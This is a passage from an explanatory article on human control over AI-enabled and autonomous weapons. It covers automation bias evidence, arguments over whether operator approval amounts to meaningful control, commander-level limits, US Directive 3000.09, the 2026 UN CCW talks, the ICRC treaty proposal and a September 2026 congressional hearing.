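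A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues is better evidence. Some players had already judged from another player's record that that player was very unlikely to cooperate. Only 6 percent of them cooperated without advice, but 44 percent did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

Neither term applies to an operator who could not reasonably have checked. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if someone with the operator's expertise could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. If a commander gives an operator ten seconds per target, video that takes a minute to find does not count, and whoever set the workload is at fault. They apply this reasoning to Lavender and call its use wrongful or malicious misuse rather than automation bias. However, they rely on disputed reports that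 reviews lasted seconds.

### Is approval enough for control?

Campaigners and diplomats often demand "meaningful human control" over attacks, a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. Many of them argue that an approval may not provide it. The argument has three premises:

1. A person controls an attack only if whether it goes ahead depends on that person's judgment of the target.
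2. It can depend on that judgment only if the person has the time, evidence, skill and authority to tell a right proposal from a wrong one and to refuse the wrong one.
3. Some operators who approve attacks lack at least one of these.

It follows that those operators do not control the attacks they approve, even though no weapon fires without them.

The evidence for the third premise is strong, at least outside combat. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study approved clearances without noticing that the automation would do something they had not asked for. The second premise is almost a matter of logic, because someone who can't tell a launcher from a farm truck can't base the decision on which it is.

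The first premise is more open to dispute. An operator who understands nothing about the targets can still stop every attack by refusing to press the button, and a frightened or exhausted operator might do so. That is real control, but only over whether the weapon fires at all. Protecting civilians requires distinguishing launchers from farm trucks, which an operator who doesn't understand the targets cannot do.

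### Control by the commander

Defenders of automated weapons reply that the important control can come earlier, when a commander chooses which types of target the machine may attack, where, for how long, and what confidence level the software must reach. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes this as the next step in a long development, from bombsights that calculated when to release a bomb to software that lets operators define a set of targets and a "kill box", the area in which a weapon may attack.

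Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The computer sets the angle better than they can, and manual corrections make crashes more likely. The pilot remains responsible even while the computer is steering. Kahn concludes that putting a human in the loop can give a false sense of security, and that testing, training and doctrine matter more.

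The catapult example shows that direct control isn't always safer. But catapult launches are nearly identical, and engineers know in advance what a good one looks like. Critics of autonomous weapons reply that a commander can't foresee particular cases in this way. Suppose a commander permits attacks on armoured vehicles in a valley between ten o'clock and midnight. At eleven, one crew climbs out and surrenders, and another vehicle stops beside a bus full of families. The rule still permits both attacks, because neither event changes the type of vehicle, the place or the time.

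Commanders have always issued general orders, and an artillery barrage, like an automated weapon, can't respond to a surrender. A commander's responsibility should depend on how much can change between the choice and the attack. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic gun for 30 seconds, with a missile approaching and no aircraft nearby, can foresee nearly everything the gun might hit. The captain could foresee much less if the machine searched for and attacked trucks around a town for a week. A commander who allows a wider area or a longer period should therefore take more of the blame.

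### American policy

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither defines "appropriate" nor requires a person to approve each attack.

The directive allows decision support and management by consent. It also allows management by exception, because its definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. Supervised systems are exempt if they defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, as Patriot and Phalanx do in their automatic modes. The directive also covers software that finds or ranks targets for an operator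 if it is inside a weapon, but probably not if it is a separate planning program such as Maven.

The directive's current force is uncertain. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January 2026 Defense Department memo on AI "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment. But in June, the advocacy group ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), addressed to the armed services committees of Congress, still cited the directive's wording as department policy. The memo may have dropped the phrase without formally amending the directive. ARI adds that federal law does not clearly prevent an AI-enabled weapon from killing a person without real human control, so American practice depends heavily on a policy that the department can change on its own.

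The United States also led the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. The declaration is not legally binding and permits all three roles. According to Kahn and colleagues, it urges states to train those who "use or approve the use of military AI capabilities" to understand the systems' limits and reduce automation bias. That wording is broad enough to include people who use decision support.

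### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. A group of government experts finished three years of work in September 2026, when 128 countries agreed on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text sets out elements for a possible future instrument and does not create new law.

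In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarizes elements that include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

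The description depends on what a weapon can do, not on its intended purpose. According to the chair's explanation on 4 September, in a separate United Nations transcript, a weapon falls outside the description if it attacks only a particular group of targets that the attack's planners chose, such as one enemy formation. If the planners specify only a category and the machine chooses which objects to attack within it, the weapon falls inside the description.

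Under this text, a system that can attack only the individual trucks an operator approves is therefore not an autonomous weapon, but one that attacks any hostile truck in a valley is. Systems managed by exception usually meet the definition, and the text permits them subject to human judgment and control. A system that can switch between consent and exception, as Patriot can, seems to meet the definition in either mode because it is capable of both.

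States disagree about what "control" means. Turkey said the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. A two-second window for a human veto could therefore satisfy some governments but not others.

The treaty's members met again in Geneva in November and failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented agreement, although a campaign coalition counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

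The change of verb was deliberate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a closed meeting that ran into the early hours of 21 November. At about 2:00 a.m. the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone. Løvold criticises the outcome, but JURIST gives the same account of the final mandate.

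These talks do not cover software that only advises people on targets. Governments discussed it separately in informal exchanges on military AI at the UN in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for that meeting, covers decisions about whom to target and how to weigh expected harm to civilians.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Its June 2026 paper, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, describes these as weapons that select targets and apply force without human intervention. This description includes management by exception, because the machine attacks even if nobody responds, but not systems in which a person must consent to each attack.

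The ICRC and the UN want to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and those that deliberately target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed restricting the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale of use, and requiring human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. Defenders of control by the commander have largely the same limits in mind, but the ICRC would make them compulsory and would not let a commander put people on the list of targets.

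In August 2026 the ICRC judged the experts' draft a sufficient basis for binding negotiations. After the November conference it said it regretted the failure to start them and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control.

| | Legal status | Consent to each attack | Management by exception | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US policy, current force uncertain | Permitted | Permitted, usually after senior review | Covered when part of a weapon |
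| Political Declaration | Voluntary | Permitted | Permitted | Covered |
| UN elements of September 2026 | No new legal duties | Outside the description if the system can do nothing more | Permitted with human judgment and control | Not covered |
| ICRC treaty proposal | Proposal | Outside the definition | Banned if unpredictable or aimed at people, otherwise restricted | Not covered |

Existing humanitarian law applies to all three roles. For example, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. A commander can't meet that duty just by showing that somebody clicked "approve". The protocol doesn't specify how long a check should take or what information the person checking should see. Some states, including the United States and Turkey, have not joined it.

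### The hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI that covered both decision support and autonomous targeting. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts.

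Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Their testimony is expert opinion rather than new experimental evidence. The warning applies even to attacks that the proposed treaty would not cover. For example, if Maven recommends a building and an officer approves the strike after glancing at an outdated record, the strike involves no autonomous weapon under either the UN's description or the ICRC's definition.
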